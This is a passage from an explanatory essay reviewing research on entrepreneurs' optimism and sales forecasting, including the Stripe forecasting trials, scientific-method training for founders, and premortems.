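In later work, they looked separately at the top 5% of optimists, who expected to live about 20 years longer than the tables predicted. According to Duke Today's *The Economic Power -- and Pitfalls -- of Optimism* (2007), optimists in general saved more and were more likely to pay their credit card balances on time. The extreme optimists worked significantly fewer hours, saved less, paid off their cards less regularly and were more likely to be day traders.

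This pattern suggests that a little optimism helps and a lot of it harms, but it could have other explanations. People who expect a long life have good reason to save and to retire late, whatever their temperament. Some of the extreme answers may have come from people who are careless with numbers, which could also explain their unpaid credit cards. We also can't convert 20 extra years of expected life into the number of percentage points by which a founder can safely overestimate her chance of success.

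General optimism may also have different effects from a specific forecast that is too high. Kaniel, Massey and Robinson (2007), in *The Importance of Being An Optimist*, followed 232 MBA students and measured their general optimism with a standard questionnaire. The optimists received job offers sooner than their classmates. They also expected higher starting salaries but didn't get them. The salary forecasts were unrelated to how soon the offers came.

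The students' general optimism hardly changed between the start of the program and the middle of the second year, and neither their grades nor their success in finding jobs explained the changes that did occur. If founders are similar, an adviser might be able to correct a founder's sales forecast without reducing the general optimism that keeps the founder calling on customers. This is only a possibility, because Kaniel and colleagues could not assign optimism at random, and looking for a job is different from running a firm.

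### Founders who revise their forecasts

Many founders expect too little. Hebert (2021), in *Learning from Errors in Entrepreneurship*, used a national survey and tax records to compare French founders' plans for growth and hiring with their companies' later results. She classed 21% of founders as too optimistic and 36% as too pessimistic. The survey questions may explain part of this pessimism, because only 24% of founders planned to hire, and those who didn't could be wrong about hiring only by expecting too little. Even so, an adviser who lowers every forecast would make many of them less accurate, and might discourage founders who already doubt themselves.

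Founders tended to correct their expectations in the next round of the survey, lowering them if they had been too optimistic and raising them if they had been too pessimistic. Learning from past errors in this way was associated with 8% more sales and 11% more employment growth over the following three years. If accurate forecasts usually reduced founders' effort, we would expect the founders who learned to grow less. But Hebert could only observe which founders learned, and good managers may both learn and grow faster.

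Hebert also found that founders who made an error in one round were less likely to repeat it in the next. Some of this would happen without any learning, because she compared founders with their own averages over a few rounds, so better rounds had to offset any that were worse than average. The comparison also left out companies that closed early.

Optimistic people seem to learn less from bad news. In *Failing to Learn from Failure*, Amore, Garofalo and Martin-Sanchez (2021) ran a laboratory experiment with 205 entrepreneurs. After negative feedback on a task, the more optimistic entrepreneurs were less likely to revise their expectations and revised them by less. According to Bocconi University's account of the research, a tendency to lower expectations was associated with more effective innovation. Among the Canadian inventors, optimists likewise spent far more than pessimists after being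 advised to stop. A blunt warning given to everyone may therefore have the least effect on the most optimistic founders, who most need it.

Leaving founders to learn from failure is an unreliable alternative. Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* describes experiments by the psychologist Lauren Eskreis-Winkler, who concludes that people learn and grow from failure less than we think.

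### Accurate when deciding, optimistic when working

People can keep the benefits of optimism by saving it for when it is useful. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which a person is weighing whether to do something, from an implemental mindset, in which she has decided and is carrying out her plan. Tenney and colleagues cite evidence that people are more optimistic once they have decided.

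Most people seem to approve of being more optimistic when working toward a goal than when making decisions. Tenney and colleagues described several characters to 80 participants, including a woman who had just invested in a new business, and gave each character's true chance of success. When a character had important decisions to make, participants recommended believing the chance was about 2 points higher than it was, which was not statistically different from recommending accuracy. When the character needed motivation to work hard, they recommended about 8 points higher. The investor was imaginary, so the study measured only what people would advise. The early experiments on the two mindsets used students.

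A real founder would find it hard to keep the two apart, because she keeps making decisions while she works. The founder in the earlier example, with a dozen orders and a 46% chance, could use that figure to decide whether to start and how much to borrow, then spend three months signing up customers without reconsidering the odds. But if a supplier offers her a discount in the fifth week for signing a two-year contract, she needs the 46% again. She could set dates for reviewing the forecast and put off large commitments until then.

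In mental contrasting, an exercise developed by the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen, a person imagines achieving something she wants and then imagines the main obstacle in her way. *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting* (Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter, 2001) tested the exercise on students. Among those who did it, students who expected to succeed became more committed to the goal, while those who expected to fail became less committed. Students who only imagined success did not adjust their commitment in this way.

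For a founder, that would mean working harder on a good venture and giving up a bad one, if her expectations are accurate. If she puts her chance of success at 70% when it is really 30%, the exercise could make her more committed to a venture she should drop, so she should correct the forecast first.

Oettingen, Mayer and Brinkmann (2010) taught the exercise to some health care managers and taught others only to imagine good outcomes. Two weeks later, the first group reported managing their time better and finding decisions easier than the second group did. These results were self-reported, and the experiment did not involve starting or closing a business.

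### Delivering criticism

Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 comparisons in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996) and found that feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons. They concluded that neither chance alone nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain the harmful cases. An adviser who only replaces criticism with praise may therefore still lower performance.

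Their explanation was that feedback helps less when it turns people's attention from the task to themselves. Telling a founder that she is a poor judge of markets encourages her to think about what sort of person she is. Pointing out that nine of her twelve orders came from friends, and suggesting ten shops to call, gives her something to do. The comparisons covered a wide range of tasks, but they measured how well people did assigned tasks, and founders also have to decide whether a task is worth doing.

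In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), Yeager and colleagues tested the effect of giving students a reason for criticism. Teachers wrote critical comments on essays by 44 seventh-grade students, and each student received the comments with a short note. Some notes said that the teacher had high expectations and knew the student could meet them. Others said only that the comments were feedback. Among Black students, 17% revised their essays after the neutral note and about 70% did after the encouraging one. Among white students, the shares were 62% and 87%. Each percentage comes from only about eleven students. In a second experiment, all the students had to revise, and those who received the encouraging note wrote better final drafts.

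Revising a school essay is nearly always worthwhile, but continuing a business may not be. If an analyst had told a Canadian inventor with a D-rated idea that she knew he could succeed, her forecast would have been false. She could honestly have told him that she was being critical because she thought he could test the idea properly, and then described a cheap test and the result that should make him stop.

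## Four trials with the sales forecasts of American firms

An adviser who wants to correct an owner's forecast can show her better figures, give her a reason to care about accuracy, let her practice, or have her think about what else might happen. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) tested a version of each in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*. They surveyed 6,594 American firms up to ten times each between 2019 and 2024 and collected 18,060 sales forecasts.

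The firms took payments through a large technology company. *Does Manager Forecasting Matter?* (Bloom, 2021), the public registration of the first two trials, identifies the company as Stripe. At least half of the firms had no more than two employees, and nearly all the respondents had founded the business or ran it. In each survey, respondents forecast their firm's Stripe revenue for the next three months. A forecast within 10% of the true figure usually earned a $25 gift card. The researchers took the true figure from Stripe's records, so they did not have to rely on respondents to report it accurately.

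### How far off the forecasts were

Only 18% of forecasts came within 10% of actual sales. Owners would have been slightly more accurate if they had forecast the same sales as in the previous quarter, even though they also knew about coming orders, new products and seasonal demand.

Bloom and colleagues measured each error like this:

forecast error = (forecast − actual sales) ÷ average of the two

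A café owner who forecasts $40,000 and sells $30,000 has an error of 10,000 ÷ 35,000, or about 29%. Dividing by the average of forecast and actual sales keeps every error between −200% and 200%, so a few firms whose sales collapse can't dominate the results.

By this measure, forecasts were 16% too high on average. The average forecast was too high in all ten waves of the survey, by 4% to 35%.

Individual owners made much larger errors in both directions. Among the 457 who made at least eight forecasts, the most pessimistic tenth were at least 37% too low on average, and the most optimistic tenth were at least 51% too high. Differences between firms accounted for 30% of the variation in these owners' errors. Chance inflates that figure, because even an unbiased owner's errors will rarely average exactly zero over eight or nine forecasts. A standard statistical adjustment lowers it to about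 20%. Still, owners tended to repeat their mistakes. An owner who had overshot by 40% in one survey overshot in the next by about 10 points more than an owner who had been accurate.

Owners were also overprecise. From the fifth wave on, they listed possible sales figures, from lowest to highest, and gave each a probability. Actual sales fell outside this range 39% of the time. The variance that owners expected, meaning the average squared distance of sales from their forecast, was about half the true variance. Their ranges would have had to be about 40% wider to match it. In the eighth wave, owners put their chance of winning the accuracy reward at 63% on average, more than three times the actual rate.

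Payments outside Stripe can't explain much of the error. On average, the firms took only about 60% of their revenue through Stripe, so some owners may have known their total sales well and misjudged how customers would pay. But firms that took more than 99% of their revenue through Stripe still forecast 15% too high on average, and their sales fell outside their ranges 37% of the time.

### Showing owners their past sales

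Every firm had a free Stripe dashboard showing its revenue by day, week, month and quarter. But an earlier draft of the study, *Rationalizing entrepreneurs' forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2022), found that only about a third of owners could report their last three months' revenue to within 10%.

In waves five to ten, the researchers asked a random half of owners to open the dashboard just before forecasting and copy their recent revenue into the survey. The other owners reported their revenue without being asked to look it up. Owners could ignore the request, so the trial measured the effect of asking them to look, which was probably smaller than the effect of looking.

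The request reduced average overoptimism by 3.7 percentage points, from 11%. It also reduced the share of outcomes outside owners' ranges by 3.3 points, from 41%, and raised the share of accurate forecasts by 2 points, from 17.2%. The average squared error fell by about 14%, mainly because owners made fewer extreme errors in either direction.

The results for firms selling more than $100,000 a year show why an adviser should look for more than overoptimism. In these waves, their forecasts were about right on average, but about three in four missed by more than 10%. Asking these firms to open the dashboard raised the share of accurate forecasts by 3.8 percentage points.

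### Paying for accuracy

In waves five, seven and nine, the researchers varied the reward at random. A quarter of owners could win nothing for accuracy, a quarter the usual $25, and the rest between $50 and $400. Owners who could win nothing spent about 50 seconds on the forecast, while those who could win $300 or more spent about 110 seconds.

Each additional $100 of reward reduced average overoptimism by 1.9 points, and the $400 reward removed around three quarters of it. But each $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 points, so $400 raised it from about 16% to 20%. The rewards had no clear effect on the average squared error or on overprecision.

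A simple example shows how bias can fall so much while accuracy barely improves. Suppose five owners forecast sales of $150,000, $130,000, $115,000, $95,000 and $70,000, and each then sells $100,000. Their forecasts are $12,000 too high on average, and only the $95,000 forecast is within 10%. If each owner lowers her forecast by $12,000, the average is exactly right. But the $95,000 forecast drops to $83,000, which is no longer within 10%, and the $115,000 forecast drops to $103,000, which is, so there is still only one accurate forecast in five. The owner who forecast $70,000 is even further off.

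The rewards worked in much the same way, lowering forecasts across the board. And the bias that owners shared was a very small part of their total error. Splitting the average squared error into bias and noise gives:

share of error due to average bias = 0.163² ÷ 0.812 = about 3%

The other 97% includes each owner's lasting optimism or pessimism, as well as random scatter. Advising every owner to cut her forecast by the average error would therefore remove the shared bias but leave most of the inaccuracy.

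### Practice forecasts and scenarios

In waves seven, nine and ten, a randomly chosen third of owners made up to ten practice forecasts before forecasting their own sales. Each time, they saw a chart of an invented firm's past revenue, forecast its next quarter, and then saw the researchers' suggested answer. This was a weighted average of the last four quarters, with a weight of about one half on the most recent and one sixth on each of the other three. If a firm had sold $60,000 in the last quarter, and $48,000, $54,000 and $42,000 in the three before, the suggested forecast would be about $54,000.

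Owners learned to do the exercise. By the last practice forecast, the gap between their answers and the suggested ones had shrunk by almost half. But their forecasts for their own firms did not improve. The share of accurate forecasts was 1.4 percentage points lower than among other owners, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The firms were invented, so there were no real outcomes to predict, and owners may have learned only to match the suggested answers. The charts also showed accurate past sales, whereas many owners did not accurately remember their own. A rule for weighting the last four quarters is little help to an owner who misremembers the most recent one. Practice might work better with the dashboard open, but Bloom and colleagues estimated each trial's effect separately.

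The last trial, in waves eight and ten, drew on research suggesting that successful forecasters of world events start by considering a wide range of outcomes. All owners gave five possible sales figures, from lowest to highest, with a probability for each. About half, chosen at random, did this just before making their main forecast, and the rest did it afterwards. Doing it first had no clear effect on any measure of accuracy.

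This was a mild test of thinking through scenarios, because it changed only the order of the questions and did not ask owners why sales might turn out low. It was the smallest of the four trials, with 2,480 responses. The results are compatible with a rise of up to about 2.5 percentage points in the share of accurate forecasts, which would be more than the dashboard achieved.

The table gives the level without each treatment, followed by the change.

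| Treatment | Average overoptimism | Sales outside the owner's range | Forecasts within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to open the dashboard | 11.0%, down 3.7 points | 41.0%, down 3.3 points | 17.2%, up 2.0 points |
| $400 reward instead of none | 10.9%, down 7.6 points | 36.0%, no clear change | 16.1%, up 3.6 points |
| Practice forecasts | 9.6%, no clear change | 38.7%, no clear change | 18.0%, no clear change |
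| Scenarios first | 17.5%, no clear change | 43.5%, no clear change | 19.8%, no clear change |

### Why the gains did not last

By the next survey, usually about six months later, Bloom and colleagues found no remaining benefit from the dashboard or the rewards. The dashboard's 2-point gain in accurate forecasts probably did not last in full, but the results are too imprecise to show whether some of the reduction in overoptimism lasted.

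The effect of the rewards unsurprisingly faded, since the waves in between offered everyone the usual $25. Bloom and colleagues suggest that owners choose to be somewhat optimistic because it motivates them, their employees or their investors, and that they can set this optimism aside when accuracy pays. If so, an owner may already use a more realistic figure when she signs a lease, and correcting her survey forecast would change little.

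The rewards lowered forecasts without giving owners any new information, which supports useful optimism as an explanation. But owners with nothing to win may instead have quickly typed in a hopeful round number. Those with more at stake took longer and gave less rounded figures, and even a reward of $25 to $50 seemed to cut the bias by more than half. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because everyone could win $25 in the first three waves and forecasts were still 22% to 35% too high on average. Useful optimism also doesn't explain why some owners' forecasts were regularly far too low.

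Bloom and colleagues suggest that owners did not return to the dashboard because they trusted their own judgment too much. The 63% chance that owners gave themselves of winning supports this, as does the 2022 draft's finding that the owners who rated themselves the best forecasters made the largest errors in the practice exercise. The researchers also calculated that checking past revenue on the dashboard earned owners the equivalent of $300 an hour in extra rewards, or perhaps $500 before tax, so it seems odd that they did not keep doing it.

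But the gain on any one forecast was tiny. With an average reward of $83.10, it comes to:

0.02 × $83.10 = $1.66

The hourly figure also assumes that looking up the revenue took only 20 of the 45 seconds that the request added to the survey. An owner could hardly have learned from experience that the dashboard helped. A gain of 2 points means one additional accurate forecast in every 50, and at two surveys a year, an owner would need 25 years to make 50 forecasts. Owners may have ignored the dashboard because they never saw it make a difference, regardless of how much they trusted their own judgment.

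Past sales figures also go out of date, so an owner who looked them up in March needs new ones in September. Supplying data helps while the data are on the screen, so an adviser should show the owner current figures each time she makes a forecast rather than count on her to look them up later. An AI assistant connected to her accounts could do this automatically. It could also remind her of her past errors, a feature this trial did not include.

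### What economists expected

In April and May 2025, Bloom and colleagues asked people on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers predict the results of studies, to guess what the trials had found. They excluded anyone who had read the paper or seen a talk on it, leaving 53 respondents, mostly economics PhD students, academics and professionals. On average, respondents expected 47% of forecasts to be accurate, but only 18% were. They also underestimated owners' overoptimism and overprecision by roughly half.

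| Treatment | Predicted change in accurate forecasts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Request to open the dashboard | Up 7.8 points | Up 2.0 points |
| $400 reward | Up 5.7 points | Up 3.5 points |
| Practice forecasts | Up 10.9 points | Down 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Scenarios first | Up 9.3 points | Down 0.6 points (not significant) |

Only the gap for the reward was small enough to be due to chance. The economists expected practice and scenarios to help most, but neither had a measurable benefit. Bloom and colleagues think the economists may have relied on earlier research, which mostly covers large companies. In a 2025 survey by the Atlanta Federal Reserve Bank, 45% of firms with at least 500 employees had a professional sales forecaster, compared with 7% of firms with fewer than ten.

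When Bloom registered the first trials, he predicted that encouraging owners to review their financial data "would dramatically improve their prediction performance". In slides for a 2022 talk, also titled *Rationalizing Entrepreneurs’ Forecasts*, he and his colleagues called the overall effects small and wrote, "We might have been over-confident ourselves".

### From forecasts to decisions

The trials measured forecasts but did not test whether owners with better forecasts hired, borrowed or spent differently, or whether a less optimistic forecast made anyone work less. In one wave, 76% of owners ranked forecasting among the top three factors in at least one decision, such as how many people to employ or how much material to buy. Owners who forecast too high also had more employees than others with similar recent sales. They may have hired for sales that never came, but the trials did not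 examine this.

Bloom and colleagues used the dashboard and reward trials to estimate whether more accurate forecasts improved productivity, growth, sales and survival. All four estimates were positive, but none was statistically significant, and the trials had improved accuracy too little to give a precise answer. For survival, the estimate is that an improvement in accuracy like the dashboard's would leave about one more firm in 400 still taking payments 7 to 12 months later, with a margin of error of more than one firm in 100 either way. The trials therefore gave no sign that better forecasts drove owners to close, although a small increase in closures could have gone unnoticed.

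To estimate what the errors might cost, the researchers also simulated 5,000 firms whose owners had biases like those in the survey. These firms built up 16% more capital than firms with unbiased forecasts and earned 14% less profit per dollar of capital. But the simulation assumes that owners invest according to their biased forecasts. If they set their optimism aside when the stakes are high, as the reward trial may suggest, the losses would be smaller.

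*Helping Small Businesses Become More Data-Driven* (Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak, 2024) did find that access to a dashboard, introduced to eBay sellers in a randomized experiment, raised their revenue by 3.6% on average. Those sellers gained a new tool, whereas the Stripe customers already had a dashboard and were only asked to open it. Sales data can also help a seller set prices or choose stock, so the extra revenue may not have come from better forecasts.

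## Teaching founders to test their hypotheses

The Stripe owners could look up last quarter's sales, but a founder who has not sold anything yet has to find out from potential customers whether her idea will work. Researchers in Italy and Britain have taught founders to test their ideas the way a scientist tests a theory, then tracked which of them shut down, changed direction or earned money.

### How the training works

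*Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) illustrates the method with a founder who plans an online service for laundry shops in Milan. She begins by writing down her theory that laundries close before working couples get home, that these couples would pay more for longer hours, and that they would collect their clothes in the evening from a central pick-up point.

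She then turns each belief into a claim that could prove false, such as "working couples in Milan want a laundry service with longer hours". Before collecting data, she decides what result would support the claim, for example at least 50% of couples saying yes. If she waited until she had seen the answers, she could talk herself into calling 35% a good result.

Next she surveys a representative sample of couples and compares the answers with her threshold. She may find that most want longer hours but few would use the pick-up point, because they would rather have their clothes delivered. She can then keep one part of her theory and drop the other, and decide whether to carry on, change the plan or close. A small survey would not settle the matter, because if 60% of 40 couples said yes, the true share could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

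In all of these trials, the founders in the comparison group were taught the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests, in which a business shows different customers different versions of an offer. But their instructors left them to decide what to use the tools for, and did not teach them to start from a theory. The trials therefore measure what the scientific method adds to an ordinary business course.

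### Closing, changing direction and revenue

The first trial, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), gave 116 Italian startups ten training sessions and followed them for about a year. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials and analyzed all 759 firms together. Most of the firms were new, though the London trial also included established small firms. Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and 9 months in London.

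The table shows the difference between founders who learned the scientific method and those who took the ordinary course. A change of direction means a major change in what the firm offered or whom it served.

| Trial | Firms | Share that closed | Changes of direction per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | Up 3.5 points (not significant) | Up 0.26 | Up €10,799 (not significant) |
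| Milan, 2017 | 250 | Up 9.6 points | No clear change | Up €1,517 (not significant) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | Up 15.8 points (weak evidence) | No clear change | Up €3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | Up 9.7 points | No clear change | Up €12,228 (not significant) |
| All four | 759 | Up 9.8 points | No clear change | Up €6,999 |

The best-established effect is that founders who had learned the method closed their firms more often and sooner. About a third of all the firms closed while the researchers followed them.

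The later trials did not replicate the first trial's finding that trained founders changed direction more often. In the combined data, trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change and 3.7 percentage points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues think that a founder with a theory has a better idea of what to try next when a test fails, so she does not keep trying one thing after another. *Small Changes with Big Impact* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Spina, 2020) gives the example of Inkdome, a startup that planned a search engine for tattoo artists. After its founders found evidence against the idea, they switched to a service that evaluated the artists' quality.

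Trained founders had higher revenue in all four trials, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned about €1.49 million, which alone raised its group's average by roughly €3,900.

### Whether founders dropped good ideas

A rise in closures could mean that the training discouraged people. Coali and colleagues examined this using the 382 founders from the 2017 Milan trial and the Turin trial. The table above already includes these founders, so they add no independent evidence on closures, but the researchers also traced them about five years later.

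Within 66 weeks, 45.3% of the trained founders had closed their projects, compared with 31.8% of the other founders. Coali and colleagues first checked whether the trained founders had closed projects that investors and other funders liked. Of the projects the trained founders closed, 1.2% had raised outside money, compared with 1.6% of those the other founders closed. This comparison is almost useless because each percentage represents one project, and projects that close early have little time to raise money.

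The researchers also asked two startup consultants to score 330 of the founders' original pitches without knowing who had been in which group. The projects that trained founders closed had scored no higher than the ones other founders closed. This is better evidence, although the consultants' scores only weakly predicted success. Projects that later raised money averaged 40 out of 100, compared with 37 for the rest.

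Counting all founders, including those who closed their projects, 36 of the 190 trained founders had turned their projects into companies by 2023, compared with 24 of the 192 others. If the training had mainly made people abandon good ideas, the trained group should have ended up with fewer companies. There is no sign that training reduced the number of companies, but the evidence that it increased the number is modest, because the gap is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between the founders.

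By then the other founders had also closed more of their projects, 82% against 76%. The training seems to have led founders to close many projects sooner that they would have closed anyway, leaving them more time for other things. On average, the trained founders had each started 0.81 new projects and the others 0.48. Similar shares, 36% and 39%, had given up on being entrepreneurs. The researchers reached 81% of the trained founders by phone but only 67% of the others. People with new projects may have been more willing to talk, so the difference in new projects could be smaller than it looks.

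### Lower estimates or better businesses

Training could raise the average revenue of surviving firms by improving those firms or just by removing weak ones. Suppose two groups of founders have the same ten ideas, which would earn €1,000, €2,000 and so on up to €10,000. If the first group drops its three weakest ideas and the second drops its five weakest, the remaining ideas earn an average of €7,000 in the first group and €8,000 in the second. The second group has a higher average even though none of its ideas improved and it earns less in total.

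Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2022), in *Understanding Probabilistic Reasoning in Innovation*, built a model to separate the two. They call the improvement in the business the learning effect, and the fall in the founder's estimate of its value the debiasing effect:

change in the founder's estimate = learning effect + debiasing effect

If training makes a business worth 10 more but its founder raises her estimate by only 4, the debiasing effect is −6. The researchers estimated the learning effect (the 10 in this example) from the revenue growth of founders who continued, correcting statistically for those who had closed their businesses. They then subtracted the learning effect from the training's effect on founders' estimates.

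This requires some strong assumptions. Founders must notice any improvement in their business at once and count it in full, because the model holds the learning effect constant and only the debiasing effect can change over time. The correction for closures relies on each founder's own forecast of whether she would close. It works only if that forecast is unrelated to her revenue except through the decision to close, but a founder with poor sales probably expects to close.

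Another problem is that the units differ, since founders rated their ideas from 0 to 100, while the learning effect is in revenue growth. In a simpler version of the model, training raised the measure of revenue growth by 1.03 and lowered the logarithm of founders' early ratings by 0.06. Subtracting the revenue effect from the ratings effect gives −1.09, almost all of which comes from revenue growth. The researchers left the model out of their 2024 paper because they found direct comparisons easier to interpret.

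Those comparisons are informative even without the model. The typical rating among trained founders fell from about 64 before the course to 58 after eight weeks, while among the others it fell only from 62 to 61. By each founder's last interview, both groups were at about 55, so the trained founders lowered their estimates sooner but did not end up lower. We can't tell whether 55 was accurate, because the scale ran from "will never make revenue" to "will achieve high revenue" and did not correspond to any amount of money.

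Founders might also close more often without becoming any less optimistic on average. Suppose a founder can earn 40 in a job, and trying out her business costs 20. If she thinks the business is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100, she should try it. She can still take the job if the business is worth 0, so she can expect (40 + 100) ÷ 2 − 20 = 50. If she instead thinks it is equally likely to be worth 45 or 55, her average estimate is still 50, but she can expect only 50 − 20 = 30 from trying it and should take the job now.

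Camuffo, Gambardella and Spina proposed this explanation and found support for it in a trial with 250 founders. Those who reasoned more scientifically because of the training gave narrower ranges for the value of their ideas, which led to more closures. The narrower ranges are an improvement only if they are justified. The owners in the Stripe and Utah studies already gave ranges that were too narrow, and a founder who does the same may overlook a small chance of a very large success.

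### Reminding owners of their mistakes

A founder may learn little from a good test if she forgets what she predicted or explains the failure away. Forgetting her prediction is a form of hindsight bias, which *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (2009) describes as seeing past events as more predictable, or one's own forecasts as more accurate, than they were. Explaining a failure away can involve misattribution, which means blaming outside events for a missed forecast caused by one's own error.

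Owners in the Utah experiment tended to remember their errors as smaller than they were. In the comparison group, the median remembered error was zero, while the actual median was 5%. Owners who remembered smaller errors tended to overestimate more. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, found a similar link among managers who competed repeatedly for bonuses and learned their results each time.

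Yang and colleagues tested whether correcting owners' memories would help. In March 2021 they randomly divided the firms into three groups, then surveyed them every month for 13 months. The median firm was seven years old and had two employees. Just before owners in one group made a new forecast, the survey showed them the growth they had predicted last time, the growth they had achieved and the difference. These reminders did not reduce overestimation, and there was only weak evidence that they made owners' ranges more realistic.

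The researchers argue that owners who could no longer forget their errors blamed them on outside events. They counted it as misattribution when an owner blamed outside events for missing a forecast but the median firm in the same industry beat its own. Owners who misattributed were no more likely than others to overestimate in the comparison group, but they were more likely to do so among owners who saw their errors.

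This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The measure caught only extreme cases, about 3% of answers in the comparison group. Owners in that group also explained the errors they remembered, which were often zero, while owners in the other group explained their real errors. That difference alone could have made the link between blame and real errors stronger in the other group.

### Writing a theory and testing it

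The third group saw the same reminders and also answered questions based on the scientific method. Each month, these owners described a belief about their business that others in the industry did not share, and what stood in its way. They proposed two plans, wrote down what would have to be true for each to work, and said how they would test it. A month later, the survey included a question about whether they had run a test.

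One owner, whom the researchers call Olivia, made expensive furniture from exotic woods and sold too little of it. She considered three explanations: too few people knew about her work, her prices were too high, or she was selling to the wrong customers. Facebook advertisements brought in little business. Discounts tripled revenue from the products on sale, but she couldn't tell whether her old prices had been too high or people just liked a sale. Smaller, cheaper pieces sold consistently well, so she added them to her range permanently.

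On average, though, the questions made owners more optimistic. They overestimated by 2.3 percentage points more than the comparison group, but their overprecision was 3.4 points (about 15%) lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that describing an unusual belief made owners more attached to it, while listing what would have to be true reminded them how much could go wrong. The extra overestimation faded over the year, but the reduction in overprecision lasted.

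The researchers went on to argue that the two stages had opposite effects, with the theory questions raising overestimation and the tests reducing it. They measured how much owners engaged with each stage by the length of their written answers. Owners who write more may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers did not compare them directly. They used the random assignment instead:

effect of engagement = effect of assignment on forecasts ÷ effect of assignment on engagement

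The researchers measured engagement with testing as the length of an owner's answer about tests minus the length of her answers about theory. The results below are for an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ.

| Comparison | Overestimation | Overprecision |
|---|---|---|
| Being assigned the questions | Up 2.32 points | Down 3.4 points |
| Writing more overall | Up 1.3 points | Down 1.9 points |
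| Writing more about tests relative to theory | Down 2.25 points | Up 3.34 points |

All three rows seem to express a single result, even though the bottom row appears to show that testing reduces overestimation. Most of the questions were about theory, so owners who received them would have written much more about theory than about tests. Being assigned the questions would then have lowered the testing measure, and dividing a rise in overestimation by a negative number makes it look like a fall. The figures fit this closely. Dividing the top row by about 1.8 gives the middle row, and dividing it by about −1.03 gives the bottom row.

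Yang and colleagues point out that the same calculation for another part of the questionnaire showed no significant effect. But the formula gives the effect of testing only if the assignment changed forecasts through testing alone, and these owners also received the theory questions and the reminders. To separate the stages, researchers would have to ask some owners only to write a theory and others to write and test one. Length is also a poor measure of engagement, because an owner who writes "raised prices, nobody left" has learned more than one who writes a page about a test she never finished.

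The questions may have helped some businesses even though they made owners more optimistic. Among owners who aimed for profit and growth, those who received the questions earned about $101,000 more per month on average. Nearly all of this difference came from firms that were already among the most profitable, and a typical firm in the study had monthly revenue of only about $15,000. For a profit-seeking firm near the bottom of the range, the estimated gain was about $380 a month, which could easily have been due to chance. Owners with other goals did not clearly gain.

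### Working too many hours

Yang and colleagues also estimated how much time owners lose to overestimation. They asked owners what profit ten more hours of work would bring and how much they would pay to avoid working those hours. The median owner expected another hour to bring in $3 more than she would pay to avoid it, so she believed she was working about the right amount. After the researchers corrected for overestimation and its effect on motivation, each extra hour left the median owner $70 worse off. They calculated that removing the median amount of overestimation would be worth about $1,000 a month to an owner, or roughly a fifth of median profits.

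This is evidence against the idea that overconfidence makes up for a weak will, as it can in Bénabou and Tirole's model. But the evidence depends on answers to hypothetical questions. It also depends on the assumptions that owners misjudge profits by as much as they misjudge revenue growth and that an extra hour earns as much as an average one. The researchers corrected the figures only for owners who overestimated, so they left out any who worked too little because they expected too little. They also did not test whether owners with better forecasts worked fewer hours.

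### AI coaches

The Utah owners answered written questions on their own, while the founders in Italy and London had instructors who told them whether a proposed test fitted their hypothesis. An AI coach could offer some of that help at any hour. The system in *AI That Helps Us Help Each Other*, for example, gives founders diagnostic questions about their assumptions.

The Utah results suggest that a coach could make a founder more overconfident by asking what makes her idea special and helping her write a persuasive answer. A coach could instead ask the laundry founder for her 50% threshold before the survey, save it, and show it to her next to the result. This would keep her from misremembering or lowering the threshold, though she could still explain away a bad result, for example by blaming the weather.

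To show that an AI coach works, researchers would have to compare founders' forecasts with their later sales, rather than look for longer or more thoughtful answers to the coach's questions. They would also have to follow those who closed their businesses as well as those who carried on, as Coali and colleagues did in Milan and Turin.

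## Premortems

A premortem is meant to help a founder think of more risks, because she can test only the ones she has thought of. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues devised the exercise for project teams, and *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) explained it to managers.

In a premortem, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally withhold for fear of offending someone. Each person then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the team keeps taking turns until all the reasons are recorded. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

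Klein's 2003 book has a longer version of the premortem that takes about an hour. In *The Pre-Mortem*, a National Weather Service handout based on it, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a failure so embarrassing that the team members have stopped speaking to each other. The crystal ball doesn't show the cause, so the team has to work it out.

In an ordinary review, the leader asks what might go wrong. Anyone who names a problem is suggesting that the plan is weaker than it looks, perhaps in front of the person who wrote it. In a premortem, the leader asks people to assume the plan has failed and explain why, so a good explanation looks helpful rather than disloyal. People also can't answer that nothing much will go wrong.

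Klein describes a team building software for military planners. In the premortem, a member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem got people to share what they already knew. A founder who works alone has no colleagues to hear from, so she may gain less.

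### The 30% figure

Klein cites one study in support of the technique, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). He writes that imagining that a future event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many guides to the premortem repeat this figure.

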